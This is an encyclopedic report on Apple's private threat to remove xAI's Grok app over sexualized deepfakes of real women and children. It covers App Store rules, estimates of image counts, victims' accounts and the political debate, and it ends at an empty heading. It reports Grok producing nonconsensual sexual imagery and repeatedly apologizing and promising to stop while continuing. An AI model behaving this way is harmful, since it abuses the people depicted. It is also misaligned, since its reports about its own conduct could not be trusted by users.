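# Apple's private threat to remove Grok from the App Store over sexual deepfakes

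## Grok, X and how Apple reviews apps

In January 2026 Apple privately warned xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, that it might remove the Grok app from the App Store because Grok was producing sexualized images of real women and children without their consent. The warning became public in April 2026, when NBC News reported on a letter that Apple had sent to three US senators on 30 January. iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff* includes a passage in which Apple told the senators that it had refused to publish a new version of the app and had notified the developer that the app could be removed.

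A sexual deepfake is a realistic sexualized image or video of a real person that someone has made or altered with AI. If the person is a minor, it can also count as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal in most countries, and in many of them even when it is made with AI. Grok's users made large numbers of sexual deepfakes around the turn of the year. Apple controls the App Store, where iPhone owners get the Grok app, but it does not run Grok and cannot switch it off.

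### xAI, X and the places where Grok made images

xAI released Grok in November 2023 as a chatbot, a program that answers written questions much as OpenAI's ChatGPT does. It added image-making in August 2024, at first with another company's model and from that December with its own. The social network X, formerly Twitter, already belonged to Musk. xAI bought it in March 2025 in an all-stock deal that Fortune (2026) put at $33 billion. A parent company, XAI Holdings, then owned both the AI business and the network, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). On 2 February 2026, three days after Apple's letter, Musk announced that his rocket company SpaceX was acquiring xAI, as Tamsut reported in *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI* (2026). The AI business has since changed its name to SpaceX Super Intelligence, but it was xAI when it dealt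 with Apple, and xAI is the simpler name for it throughout.

X and Grok are separate apps in the App Store, but people at the time were imprecise about who owned them. The senators attributed both to X Corp, the company behind the social network, and shortened the company's name to "X". In quotations from January 2026, "X" can therefore mean the company, the network or the app.

Users could make images with Grok in several places. The most visible was public reply threads on X, where a user could answer someone else's post and ask Grok to alter the photo, and Grok would post the result in the same thread. X also had an image editor that let users have Grok change a picture without asking publicly, and a separate tab for conversations with Grok. The standalone Grok app, which reached iPhone users worldwide in January 2025, offered chat and image-making without X, as did Grok's website. xAI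 calls its tool for making images and videos Grok Imagine. iDrop News reported that Mati Roy, a former project lead at xAI, boasted in a post, which has since disappeared, that the tool's videos had a "spicy mode" capable of nudity.

A change in one of these places did not necessarily affect the others. In the second week of January, X seemed to have stopped non-paying users from getting images in public replies. Paying subscribers still had the tools, and so did anyone who opened the Grok tab or the Grok app, according to MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps*, which drew on The Verge. Apple could act against the X and Grok apps, but App Review does not cover websites opened in a browser. Apple recommends the web to developers whose ideas do not suit its store, writing in the introduction to its *App Review Guidelines* (2025) that "there is always the open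 internet".

### From submission to removal

App Review is Apple's check of every new app and update before it appears in the App Store. In most of the world the store is the only official source of iPhone apps, though Apple also permits other marketplaces in the European Union. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* lists 9,100,620 submissions for the year, of which Apple rejected 2,093,244, or 23 percent. According to MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026), nearly 800,000 of those rejections were of updates, and both people and AI review submissions. Most rejections have nothing to do with offensive content. Apple recorded 1,354,418 under its performance rules, which cover things like crashes and missing information, and 151,159 under its safety rules.

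A developer first uploads a finished version through App Store Connect, Apple's site for managing apps. To let reviewers try the app, the developer must also provide a working login, notes on each new feature, and a live connection to any servers the app depends on. Under rule 2.3.1, Apple forbids "hidden, dormant or undocumented features" and rejects submissions whose notes describe the changes only in general terms. The version then waits in a queue for review. On average, Apple completes 90 percent of reviews in less than 24 hours, according to its *App Review*, but it may take longer if an app is complex or raises new issues.

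If the version passes, the developer can release it. If it fails, Apple rejects it and sends a message explaining how it violates the guidelines. The developer can reply and attach screenshots or other documents until they resubmit, according to Apple's *Reply to App Review messages*. Developers normally then submit a corrected version. In 2025, Apple approved 387,087 submissions that it had first rejected. A developer who thinks Apple has misunderstood the app or treated it unfairly can instead appeal to the App Review Board, once for each rejected submission, giving specific reasons why the app complies. Repeated rejections under the same rule make later reviews slower.

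Apple will approve a bug fix for an app already in the store even if the app breaches the guidelines, but it expects the developer to fix the breach in the next version. This exception does not cover legal or safety issues. The rules on sexual content are in the "Safety" chapter of the guidelines, so Apple could presumably have held back even routine bug fixes to Grok for as long as the dispute lasted.

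A rejection applies to a single version and does not remove the app from the store. Apple's *App and submission statuses* lists "Rejected" as a label for a version or an item under review, and uses a separate set of labels for whether the app is available in a given country. So when Apple rejected Grok's update, anyone could still download the previous version. Removing the app would have stopped new users from downloading it.

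Apple keeps checking apps after approving them. According to Apple's *App Store Improvements*, it contacts the developer of a problem app and asks for the changes needed to keep it in the store, but it immediately removes apps that crash on launch. Of the 166,899 apps that Apple removed in 2025, it removed 90,608 for fraud and 72,271 in a continuing clean-up of outdated software. Removals over content were rare by comparison, with 360 under the rule on sexual and pornographic material and 241 under the rule on user-generated content. Developers appealed against removals 26,305 times in 2025, and Apple restored 423 apps. Apple notes that most of the appeals concerned apps it had removed for illegality or fraud, so the figure is a poor guide to how a company like xAI would have fared.

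### The rules in January 2026

The guidelines that applied in January 2026 date from 13 November 2025. They give Apple a good deal of discretion. Apple says it will reject apps for anything it believes is "over the line", and it explains where the line is by quoting a Supreme Court justice's remark, "I'll know it when I see it".

Rule 1.1, on objectionable content, is the broadest of the rules that bear on Grok. It bars content that is offensive, upsetting, meant to disgust, "in exceptionally poor taste or just plain creepy". Its examples include mean-spirited content (1.1.1), particularly where the app is likely to humiliate, intimidate or harm a targeted individual, which fairly describes what a sexual deepfake does to the person in it. Another example is overtly sexual or pornographic material (1.1.4), which Apple defines as "explicit descriptions or displays of sexual organs or activities"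 whose purpose is erotic rather than aesthetic or emotional.

That definition fits some of Grok's output better than the rest. Much of the January coverage concerned pictures of women and children in bikinis or underwear, which might show no sexual organs or acts. On a narrow reading, such pictures fall outside 1.1.4, but it is much harder to argue that they fall outside 1.1. The three senators cited both rules and wrote that sexualized images of women and children who had not consented must count as "just plain creepy" under any definition.

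Rule 1.2 covers user-generated content. Any app with such content, including a social network, must have "a method for filtering objectionable material from being posted to the app". It must also let users report offensive content and get a timely response, and it must be able to block abusive users. Its developer must publish contact details. Under the same rule, apps that users end up using "primarily" for pornographic content, or for the "objectification of real people", do not belong in the store, and Apple may remove them without notice.

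xAI could have used the word "primarily" in its defense, because people use X and Grok for many purposes besides sexual images, however numerous those images were. A nudify app has no such defense, because all it does is make fake nude or sexual images from ordinary photos of real people. But the duty to filter has no threshold, so even an app with one abusive user in a thousand needs a filter that works.

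Whether a picture that Grok makes at a user's request counts as user-generated is debatable but makes little difference. Under rule 4.7, Apple holds developers responsible for any chatbot their app offers and requires the same filtering, reporting and blocking as for user-generated content. Under the legal chapter of the guidelines, apps must also comply with the law wherever they are available, and Apple will notify the authorities in extreme cases, such as apps that facilitate the exploitation of children.

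Neither 1.1 nor 1.2 mentions AI, altered photographs or the consent of the person in the picture. Apple was applying general language to a product it probably did not have in mind when it wrote the guidelines, and it changed its rules on such apps only in October 2026. Before that, it made a smaller amendment, adding random and anonymous chat to the unwelcome categories in 1.2. Milan reported that change in *Apple tightens App Store guidelines for chat apps* (2026) on 7 February, too late for it to have affected the January exchange.

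### What App Review cannot reach

App Review examines the Grok app, but the model that produces the images runs on xAI's servers. The app sends the user's photo and written request to those servers and displays what they return. The servers also handle requests from X and from Grok's website.

Rejecting an update therefore does not change the model. The earlier version of the app stays in the store and on people's phones, sends the same requests and receives the same pictures. xAI can make the model stricter or more permissive at any time without submitting anything to Apple. Changes made on a server can also be quick. In July 2026, a researcher reported that Grok Build, a separate xAI product for coding, was uploading users' entire code repositories to the company. xAI stopped the uploads later the same day by changing a setting on its servers.

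xAI could fix the Grok model without waiting for App Review, so a rejection by Apple could not delay that fix. But xAI could also get an app approved and loosen the model's restrictions the following week, without submitting a new version that would prompt another review.

Apple's written rules cover more than its reviewers inspect. Rule 2.5.2 bars an app from downloading code that "introduces or changes features or functionality", which prevents a developer from swapping in a different app after approval. The rule doesn't cover pictures or a change in what a model will draw, because neither is code. Rule 2.3.1 requires developers to describe product changes to the reviewers, but they do so when they submit an app or update. Rule 4.7 comes closest to Grok's case. It treats chatbots as software "not embedded in the binary" (the compiled program the developer uploads) and lets Apple reject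 an app whose chatbot breaks the guidelines, so xAI was answerable to Apple for what its servers produced.

In a few hours, a reviewer can see nearly everything a customer might see in a banking app or most games. An image model like Grok's accepts any photo and any wording, so a reviewer can test only some of the possible requests. Approval therefore shows only how Grok's servers responded to those requests during the review.

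A rejection still gives Apple leverage. Until Apple approves an update, xAI cannot use the App Store to give iPhone users a redesigned app or any feature that needs new code on the phone. If xAI does nothing, Apple can remove the app.

### People who already have the app

Removal also leaves copies already on phones working. In its guidance on clearing out old software, Apple tells developers that their app "will remain fully functional for current users", who can still make purchases in it. That guidance covers neglected apps rather than safety, but contested removals have worked in much the same way. In January 2021, Apple removed the social network Parler until it could show that it was able to moderate dangerous content, and copies already on phones kept running. Fortune (2021) noted that Apple had apparently never stopped a major app from operating on all active iPhones. Removal takes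 effect slowly, because an app generally needs an update at least every few years to stay compatible with new versions of the iPhone's software.

The removal of TikTok in the United States in January 2025 shows what users lose when Apple removes an app. A US law required Apple to remove apps made by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and Apple ended downloads and updates for American users, according to MacRumors' *Apple Explains Why It Removed TikTok From the App Store* (2025). The apps stayed on devices that already had them, but users could not download them again after deleting them or move them to a new phone, as 9to5Mac reported from Apple's support document. When a developer withdraws an app voluntarily, by contrast, existing users still receive updates and can normally download it again, according to Apple's *Manage availability for your app on the App Store*. TikTok also stopped working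 on American phones that weekend because the company made its service unavailable, which Apple could not have done because it does not run TikTok's servers. Apple restored the ByteDance apps on 13 February 2025.

If Apple had removed the Grok app in January 2026, new users could not have installed it from the App Store. Existing users could have kept making images until they changed phones or the app became too outdated to run, as long as xAI's servers still supported it. Grok would also have remained available on its website through the iPhone's browser, and inside the X app unless Apple removed that too.

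## The flood of sexualized images, December 2025 to January 2026

X users were getting Grok to undress women in photos almost nine months before Apple wrote to the senators. Maiberg (2025), in *Grok AI allegedly misused to 'Remove Clothes' from women's photos on X*, reported the practice for the technology site 404 Media on 6 May 2025, after Kolina Koltai of the investigative group Bellingcat had pointed it out. Grok refused to make anyone fully nude, but according to Gizmodo it replied in the same thread with a picture of the woman in lingerie or a bikini, or occasionally with a link to a separate chat that held the picture. Dozens of users seemed to be involved. The practice apparently first caught on in Kenya, where Citizen Digital's *Kenyans on X raise alarm after users use Grok AI chatbot* reported that women were angry and that one user asked whether the law offered any remedy. Grok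 began to refuse such requests after the 404 Media report, according to Digital Camera World, but it was granting them again by December.

xAI introduced a "spicy mode" on the Grok website in August 2025, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates algorithms. Civil society and child safety groups warned in a letter that year that xAI was one small step from "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". Three experts on X's policies told Reuters that the company had ignored such warnings (*Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women*, 2026).

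The trend took off in the last days of December. *Live Coverage* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), a running timeline on the news site Futurism, dates the first growth to 20 to 22 December. On 24 December Musk announced X's image editor, which let users edit pictures other people had posted without their permission or knowledge. Other sources date the launch to 29 December, so the feature may have taken some days to reach everyone. On 28 December Grok's account posted an apology for making sexualized images of two girls aged roughly 12 to 16. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

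*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), dates the surge in interest to Musk's post. Grok posted 311,762 images of all kinds on X in the nine days before the post and more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days from 31 December. The timing fits, but the editing feature was only days old and the trend was already growing, so these totals cannot show how much of the rise Musk caused.

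### One request, in public

Nudify apps had existed for years, but Reuters noted that most had stayed on niche websites and Telegram channels, and they usually took some effort or money. With Grok, a user only had to write one short sentence under a stranger's photo, and the woman and anyone reading her post could see the result. AI Forensics found that plain requests worked, so users did not have to trick Grok. In The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who specializes in online sex crimes, called the scale unprecedented because Grok was free and had a built-in distribution system.

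*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the first of AI Forensics' studies of Grok, is based on 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 95.3 percent were replies, and 97.5 percent of the replies came from someone other than the original poster. These figures cover every kind of request, including ordinary questions, and at least a quarter of the posts asked for an image. The gender of most users who asked for images was unclear, but about 83 percent of those whose profile picture or first name indicated a gender appeared to be male.

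### The people in the pictures

Julie Yukari, a 31-year-old musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo of herself with her cat just before midnight on New Year's Eve. The next day she saw notifications that users were asking Grok to undress her. She told Reuters she thought little of it because she assumed Grok would refuse. Nearly naked pictures of her soon circulated on X, and when she protested there, copycats asked for more explicit ones. She described "feeling shame for a body that is not even mine".

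Maddie, a 23-year-old pre-medical student who withheld her full name, found on New Year's Day that two strangers had altered a picture of her and her boyfriend in a bar. She and her friends reported the images to X and never heard back. She also reported another post by one of the strangers, and X replied that it broke no rules. Other websites had only recently started to take down fake images of an influencer known as BBJess when Grok users began making new ones. As with Yukari, the abuse got worse after she objected publicly.

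Some users treated the pictures a woman had already posted as permission to sexualize her. Mikomi, a costume performer who posts erotica, told Bloomberg that people used Grok to sexualize her in ways she had never agreed to, and that one mocked her for having had cancer. She posted a notice refusing consent and blocked Grok's account, but neither worked. She could not leave X because she depended on it for her job. Staying off X would not have fully protected her anyway. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Landers, Cuevas and Craig in a PBS interview that other people can post a picture of someone who has no account, or of that person's child.

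The best-known person to speak out was Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children. She told reporters on 5 January that Grok users had made many sexualized images of her, including one made from a photo of her at 14. Ten days later she sued xAI. She told CBS that Grok had confirmed that she did not consent and said it would stop, "and then it continued to produce more and more images".

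Other women who argued with Grok in their replies had the same experience. Grok often apologized and promised to remove the pictures, but many stayed online. Its apologies were generated text like any other answer, and they evidently did not affect what it drew next. On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post in which Grok's account admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes. There is reason to discount that post on the same grounds. When Reuters asked xAI itself about sexualized images of children on X, the company replied, "Legacy Media Lies."

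### Counting the images on X

Several groups tried to measure the trend while it was happening. They mostly used what they could see on X, so the figures here don't cover the standalone Grok app.

Reuters made the smallest count. For ten minutes around midday US Eastern time on 2 January, its reporters tallied public requests for Grok to edit photos so that the people in them appeared to wear bikinis. They found 102 requests, most of them targeting young women. Grok complied fully with at least 21 and partly with seven more, or 27 percent in total. The true rate could be higher, because most of the requests disappeared from X within 90 minutes. Reuters said it could not determine the full scale of the surge.

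Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analyzed the images that Grok's account posted over 24 hours from 5 to 6 January and identified about 6,700 an hour as sexually suggestive or "nudifying", or some 160,000 in the day. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, mistakenly gave 6,700 as the total for the whole day. Bloomberg reported that the other top five websites for such material "averaged 79" new images an hour. heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* treated 79 as the five sites' combined output, which would make Grok's output about 85 times theirs. If 79 is the average for each site, Grok's output was about 17 times their combined total.

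Oh also calculated that 85 percent of Grok's images overall were sexualized, the highest share in any of the studies. If that share held during her 24 hours, Grok was posting about 7,900 images an hour, but the Times's total averages about 20,000 an hour. Oh may therefore have captured only part of what Grok posted, which would make her hourly figure too low.

Bouchaud's study for AI Forensics also examined 20,000 images that Grok posted from 25 December to 1 January at the request of about 8,500 users. Bouchaud collected them without filtering for content and used Gemini, Google's AI model, to describe each one. Of the images, 53 percent showed people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini, and 81 percent of those images were of women. A manual check of 100 images confirmed the proportions. Only 6 percent showed public figures whom Gemini recognized, so most of the people shown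 were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

The study's best-known finding is that 2 percent of the images, or about 400, showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. That figure includes fully dressed children, as well as 18-year-olds, who are adults. Bouchaud reviewed these images by hand and found 30 of young or very young women and girls in minimal attire. Most of the other examples began when teenagers posted pictures of themselves with a harmless request to Grok. Other users, mostly men, then asked for something degrading or sexual.

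*Grok'd*, a rapid analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), collected 1,625 abusive requests on 7 January. Of these requests, 72 percent involved images of women, and 98 percent of those were sexualized. Because CIR looked only at abusive requests, its figures show who was targeted but not how common the abuse was.

### 1.8 million or three million

The two largest estimates were both published on 22 January, one by the Times and the other by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. Musk had sued the CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed that suit, and an appeal was pending. Both estimates cover images that Grok posted publicly on X.

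| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January (9 days) | 11 days from 29 December |
| All images posted by Grok | 4.4 million | About 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000 |
| People counted | Women | Men, women and children |
| Test for "sexualized" | An AI model judged the image sexual | Photorealistic; sexual poses or situations, underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or sexual fluids |
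| Share sexualized | At least 41 percent | 65 percent |
| Estimate | 1.8 million | 3,002,712 |

The Times got its total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts from X. The newspaper used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and staff checked a selection by hand. It then applied the resulting share to all nine days, assuming that the first and last days resembled the week in between. CCDH classified its sample with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, according to Red Hot Cyber. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* reports that people also reviewed the sample, citing a CCDH spokesperson. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports 12,995 sexualized images out of 20,000, of which 101 probably showed children. CCDH scaled both numbers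 up to the full total, so each image in the sample represents about 231 on X.

The longer period explains very little of the gap. Applying the Times's 41 percent to CCDH's larger total gives about 1.9 million. Counting men explains more of the gap. Women made up 81 percent of the people in minimal attire in Bouchaud's sample. If the same share applies to CCDH's three million sexualized images, about 2.4 million showed women and nearly 600,000 showed men.

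That would leave roughly half a million images of women that CCDH counted and the Times did not. The most likely reason is that CCDH included anyone in swimwear, whereas a model that classifies pictures as sexual or not may exclude an ordinary beach photo. The Times also called its estimate conservative. This breakdown is rough, because most of Bouchaud's images date from before the surge. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* attributes to CCDH a figure of almost two million images of women. In that case images of men would account for nearly the whole gap, but the figure may be the Times's estimate, misattributed to CCDH.

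CCDH's sample of 20,000 random images is large enough that chance would shift the 65 percent figure by less than one percentage point either way. Its estimate of 23,338 sexualized images of children is less precise because it rests on only 101 pictures. Chance alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, without allowing for mistakes in judging age. Bouchaud found only 30 such images in a sample of the same size, but used a narrower definition and mostly covered the period before the peak. CCDH also estimated that Grok made about 9,900 sexualized cartoon images of children, which CCDH left out of its main figure. On 15 January, 29 percent of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X.

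The CCDH and Times estimates both cover sexualized images in general, not only deepfakes, and neither accounts for consent. CCDH did not look at users' requests or the original photos, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* pointed out, so its three million includes invented people, photos that were already revealing, and pictures of people who had agreed to them. The number of real people whom Grok undressed against their will is unknown, though victims' accounts and the requests researchers collected suggest it was large.

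### The Grok app and website

Apple judged the X app and the Grok app separately, and there is much less evidence about the Grok app. Whatever people made in that app or on Grok's website stayed private unless they shared it, so outside researchers had no total count.

In early January, Wired found that Google's search results included Grok content that people had passed on with the "share" button, apparently without realizing that it would become public. AI Forensics recovered about 800 items from Grok's standalone service and found that almost 10 percent seemed to show very young people, in photorealistic detail, engaged in sexual activity. That percentage cannot be extrapolated to the whole service the way CCDH extrapolated from its sample, because the items were only those that researchers could recover, and people who share such material may not be typical users.

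The items are still good evidence of what the service could produce. AI Forensics concluded that Grok's website and app could make images far more explicit than those from Grok's public account on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and reports child sexual abuse material (CSAM), gave similar evidence in *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026). It said on 8 January that users of a dark web forum were boasting of having made sexualized images of girls with Grok Imagine. Its analysts confirmed finding images of children aged 11 to 13, apparently made with the tool, that would be CSAM under UK law.

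On 13 and 14 January, after X had begun restricting Grok's public replies, fewer than 10 percent of the images that AI Forensics sampled there showed people in minimal attire, down from about half. However, when the group analyzed 2,000 conversations that users had held with Grok directly, the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It reported to French regulators some of the material, which seemed to depict minors. On 22 January, Conger and colleagues wrote that X's new limits did not apply to the Grok app or website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

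## Public demands that Apple remove X and Grok, January 2026

On Friday 9 January 2026, three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores. Ron Wyden of Oregon, Edward Markey of Massachusetts and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico sent one letter to Apple chief executive Tim Cook and Google chief executive Sundar Pichai, asking for a written answer by 23 January. NBC News first reported the letter, according to *Democratic senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app stores* (Satter, 2026).

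The senators could not force either company to act. Republicans controlled Congress, and federal authorities had taken no public action over Grok. But Apple and Google could remove an app the same day without a new law or court order, which is probably why they faced so much of the pressure that month.

### The senators' letter

Wyden, Markey and Luján wanted both apps removed "until X's policy violations are addressed", a suspension that X could end by fixing the problem. They cited Apple's rules on "creepy" and pornographic content. They also cited a Google rule that requires apps to prohibit "content that facilitates the exploitation or abuse of children", with immediate removal for violations, according to CyberScoop's *Dems pressure Google, Apple to drop X app*. Google's rule specifies the harm and leaves less to the company's judgment than Apple's rules do.

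The senators wrote that Grok's pictures included women being sexually abused, humiliated, hurt and killed. They also said researchers had found an archive of material from the Grok app containing nearly 100 potential CSAM images made since August. The figure in the accompanying press release, Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, is "more than 70". The lower figure fits better if this is the archive AI Forensics recovered, which had about 800 items, almost 10 percent of which seemed to show very young people.

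The night before, X had limited Grok's image generation in public replies to paying subscribers. Wyden said the change would only "make some of its users pay for the privilege of producing horrific images", in a statement quoted in Smalley's *Lawmakers call on app stores to remove Grok, X over sexualized deepfakes*. CyberScoop reported that users on social media said they could still make such images without paying.

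The senators also wrote that inaction would "make a mockery of your moderation practices" and undermine what both companies had claimed "in public and in court". Apple defends its control over iPhone apps partly by saying that apps it has checked are safer than apps people download directly. According to MacRumors, the senators called this safety principle "core" to the companies' lobbying against bills to increase competition between app stores, and to their defense against claims that they abuse their market power through their payment systems. If Apple left Grok alone, its opponents could cite this the next time it told a judge or a committee that its control protects people.

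Grok was a harder test than most apps of the claim that the App Store is safer on average, though one bad app does not disprove that claim. The abuse was public, the apps were popular, and the developer was a large company whose owner could cause problems for Apple. A store that enforces its rules only against small developers protects its customers much less than Apple has claimed.

### Get Grok Gone

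Five days later, on 14 January, 28 organizations jointly sent one letter to Cook and another to Pichai. UltraViolet, an American women's rights group, organized the letters as part of a campaign called Get Grok Gone and also ran a public petition. The letter to Cook is UltraViolet's *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women’s Rights Organizations* (2026). Its signatories included the National Organization for Women, Equality Now, the child safety groups Fairplay and ParentsTogether Action, the Consumer Federation of America, and Free Press. MoveOn and Women's March, which campaign on many progressive causes, also signed, as did #TeslaTakedown, a protest movement against Musk's car company. The coalition had wide expertise in the subject, but some of its members had opposed Musk before Grok generated any sexual deepfakes.

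UltraViolet and its coalition partners demanded that Apple and Google remove both X and Grok immediately, since people could use Grok in either app. Unlike the senators, the coalition set no condition for the apps' return. It told Cook that they broke Apple's requirement to obey the law, its ban on overtly sexual material, and its rule against apps that people use "primarily" for bullying or for the objectification of real people. The word "primarily" made the last charge the hardest to prove. The coalition cited Genevieve Oh's figure of 85 percent for sexualized images, but that is a share of Grok's images, not of everything people do with the two apps. In the letter to Pichai, the coalition listed five Google policies, including one specifically about AI-generated content, which Apple's rules lacked.

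The coalition used Oh's figure of about 6,700 sexualized images an hour and also an estimate from Copyleaks, a content analysis firm, of "roughly one nonconsensual sexualized image per minute". The first rate is more than 100 times the second, and the coalition did not explain the gap. Copyleaks counted only nonconsensual images, but that difference seems unlikely to account for a gap that large. The coalition's case did not depend on which figure was right, since even one such image a minute would be an extraordinary number for an app in Apple's store.

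The coalition accused both companies of "not just enabling NCII and CSAM, but profiting off of it" (NCII is nonconsensual intimate images). It did not say how they profited or how much. The obvious source is the commission that Apple and Google normally take on subscriptions people buy inside apps. Once X reserved some image-making for subscribers, anyone who subscribed on an iPhone for that feature would typically have been paying Apple as well as X. The letter to Cook also described the new paywall as doing "nothing but monetize" the abuse. The charge is plausible, though nobody has shown how many people subscribed for that reason, and the money would have been trivial to Apple. It is better read as an objection to Apple earning anything from such an app than as an explanation of why Apple kept it.

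Campaigners were blunter in UltraViolet's press release, *Open Letter Signed by Coalition of 28 Organizations* (2026). Jenna Sherman, UltraViolet's campaign director, called Apple and Google's silence "deafening". Brendan Bouffard, a lawyer at Fairplay, asked what the two companies were waiting for and said they must remove Grok if it could not be made safe. He and others also wanted legislation. The Senate had passed the DEFIANCE Act the day before, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue for damages, but the bill was not yet law.

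### The press turns on Cook and Pichai

Elizabeth Lopatto of The Verge wrote the column that other technology writers quoted most, "Tim Cook and Sundar Pichai Are Cowards". She had assumed that Apple and Google would remove X from their stores, and concluded that Cook and Pichai were "terrified of Elon Musk". Lopatto had sat through the trial of the antitrust suit that Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, brought against Apple. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Tim Cook and Sundar Pichai Are Cowards*, she recalled Apple's complaint at the trial that people could use Epic's software to reach a storefront with "offensive and sexualized" games. Like the senators, she saw a contradiction, because Apple had told a court that sexual content in another company's store was a danger and she thought it was now tolerating far worse in its own.

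In Six Colors' *Apple cowardly still has not pulled X and Grok* (2026), Dan Moren complained that Apple was helping new users find the apps, since X was first in the App Store's News chart and Grok was the third most popular free app. He suspected that Apple hoped the scandal would pass. He also doubted that customers could do anything about it, because too few would leave Apple to matter and the only real alternative, Google, was behaving the same way. Reece (2026), a software developer, argued that if Apple and Google weren't ready to ban X, they could at least stop recommending it in their charts.

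The critics disagreed about why Apple was holding back. In Daring Fireball's *‘Fuck You, Make Me’ Without Saying the Words* (2026), John Gruber argued that Lopatto was wrong about whom Cook and Pichai feared. He thought they feared President Trump, Musk's ally, and with good reason. He wanted them to enforce their published rules and remove both apps without going to war with the president, leaving Musk and the administration to defend the images in public or in court. Nick Heer of Pixel Envy suggested a legal explanation, though he called it "a terrible argument". Apple's lawyers might have advised against anything that looked like an attack on a rival, because xAI was already suing Apple over competition.

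These writers were outside Apple and could not have known that it was dealing with xAI in private that month. They correctly complained that Apple had said nothing publicly, but they wrongly inferred that it was doing nothing.

### The case against removal

Many X users never asked Grok to undress anyone. X had 520 million users in December 2025, according to a SpaceX stock market filing reported by Social Media Today, though X itself had been claiming 600 million. In *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, DiResta and Szóka (2026) were appalled by the images but thought the app stores might have a good reason for not acting, because a ban would also block the great deal of ordinary expression that people use X and Grok for.

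Removal might have had limited reach, since X's website and the copies already on phones would have kept working. DiResta and Szóka also noted that X could easily have got its apps restored by suspending image editing until it had fixed the problem. That is the best answer to the objection about innocent users, because X would have largely controlled how long any ban lasted.

Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, objected that the senators were singling out one company. "All major AIs have documented instances of going off the rails," he wrote on X on 9 January, adding that every major AI company tries to prevent this and none does it perfectly. PC Gamer's *Epic Games CEO Tim Sweeney argues banning Twitter* quotes him calling it "basic crony capitalism" for politicians to demand that a store crush an opponent's company. The senators thought Apple should use its control over the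 App Store or stop boasting of it. Sweeney, who has long fought Apple over that control, thought Apple should not have it because politicians would always want to use it.

Other tools could also make sexual deepfakes, and nudify apps existed to do so. The journalist Patrick Klepek replied to Sweeney that an AI slipping past its guardrails "is not the same as actively excusing content for pedophiles". DiResta and Szóka supported Klepek's point by comparing Grok with Google's Gemini. When Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian Nazis, Google switched off its image generation until it had a fix, whereas Musk began charging for Grok's. They also stressed that Grok could make a picture and publish it to a large audience in one step. The comparison with Gemini partly answers Sweeney's argument about selective enforcement, because it gives the stores a reason to treat Grok differently that is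 unrelated to Musk's politics. PC Gamer's writer accused Sweeney of hypocrisy because Epic's own store had recently banned an art game, *Horses*, but that does not answer his argument.

Musk said that calls to curtail Grok were an attempt to "suppress free speech". Azaleea Carlea, legal director of the Women's Legal Defense and Education Fund, which signed the coalition's letters, answered that making sexual deepfakes "is not free speech—it is technology-facilitated abuse". US law mostly supports her on images of children. According to DiResta and Szóka, several federal appeals courts have held that the First Amendment does not protect CSAM made by altering pictures of real children. The Supreme Court has not ruled on nonconsensual intimate images of adults, though six state supreme courts have upheld laws against them. Some of Grok's bikini pictures were probably legal, but Apple may still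 refuse to carry them because the First Amendment restricts the government, not a private store.

Sweeney's worry about politicians is harder to dismiss, and Carlea's answer does not address it, because the senators wanted Apple to remove all of X, not just the images. Lawyers use the term "jawboning" for officials pressing a private company to suppress speech. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the National Rifle Association, which had accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to stop doing business with it. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* (2025) explains that much depends on whether an official threatens to use legal powers. The three senators, who were in the minority, had no power to fine or prosecute Apple, and the passages of their letter that news outlets published contain no explicit threat. Apple, which faced bills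 on app store competition, might still have read the letter's reference to those bills as a threat. The senators themselves complained in the letter that Apple had removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting immigration agents, under government pressure, but they argued that, unlike Grok, it had not created or hosted anything illegal.

In June 2026 Wyden and the Republican senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill against jawboning, which the Senate Commerce Committee announced in *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights*. The bill would let victims sue over coercion by government agencies and employees, according to AEI's *The JAWBONE Act*. Wyden presumably regards his January letter as persuasion, which officials are free to attempt, rather than coercion.

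### What Apple and Google said at the time

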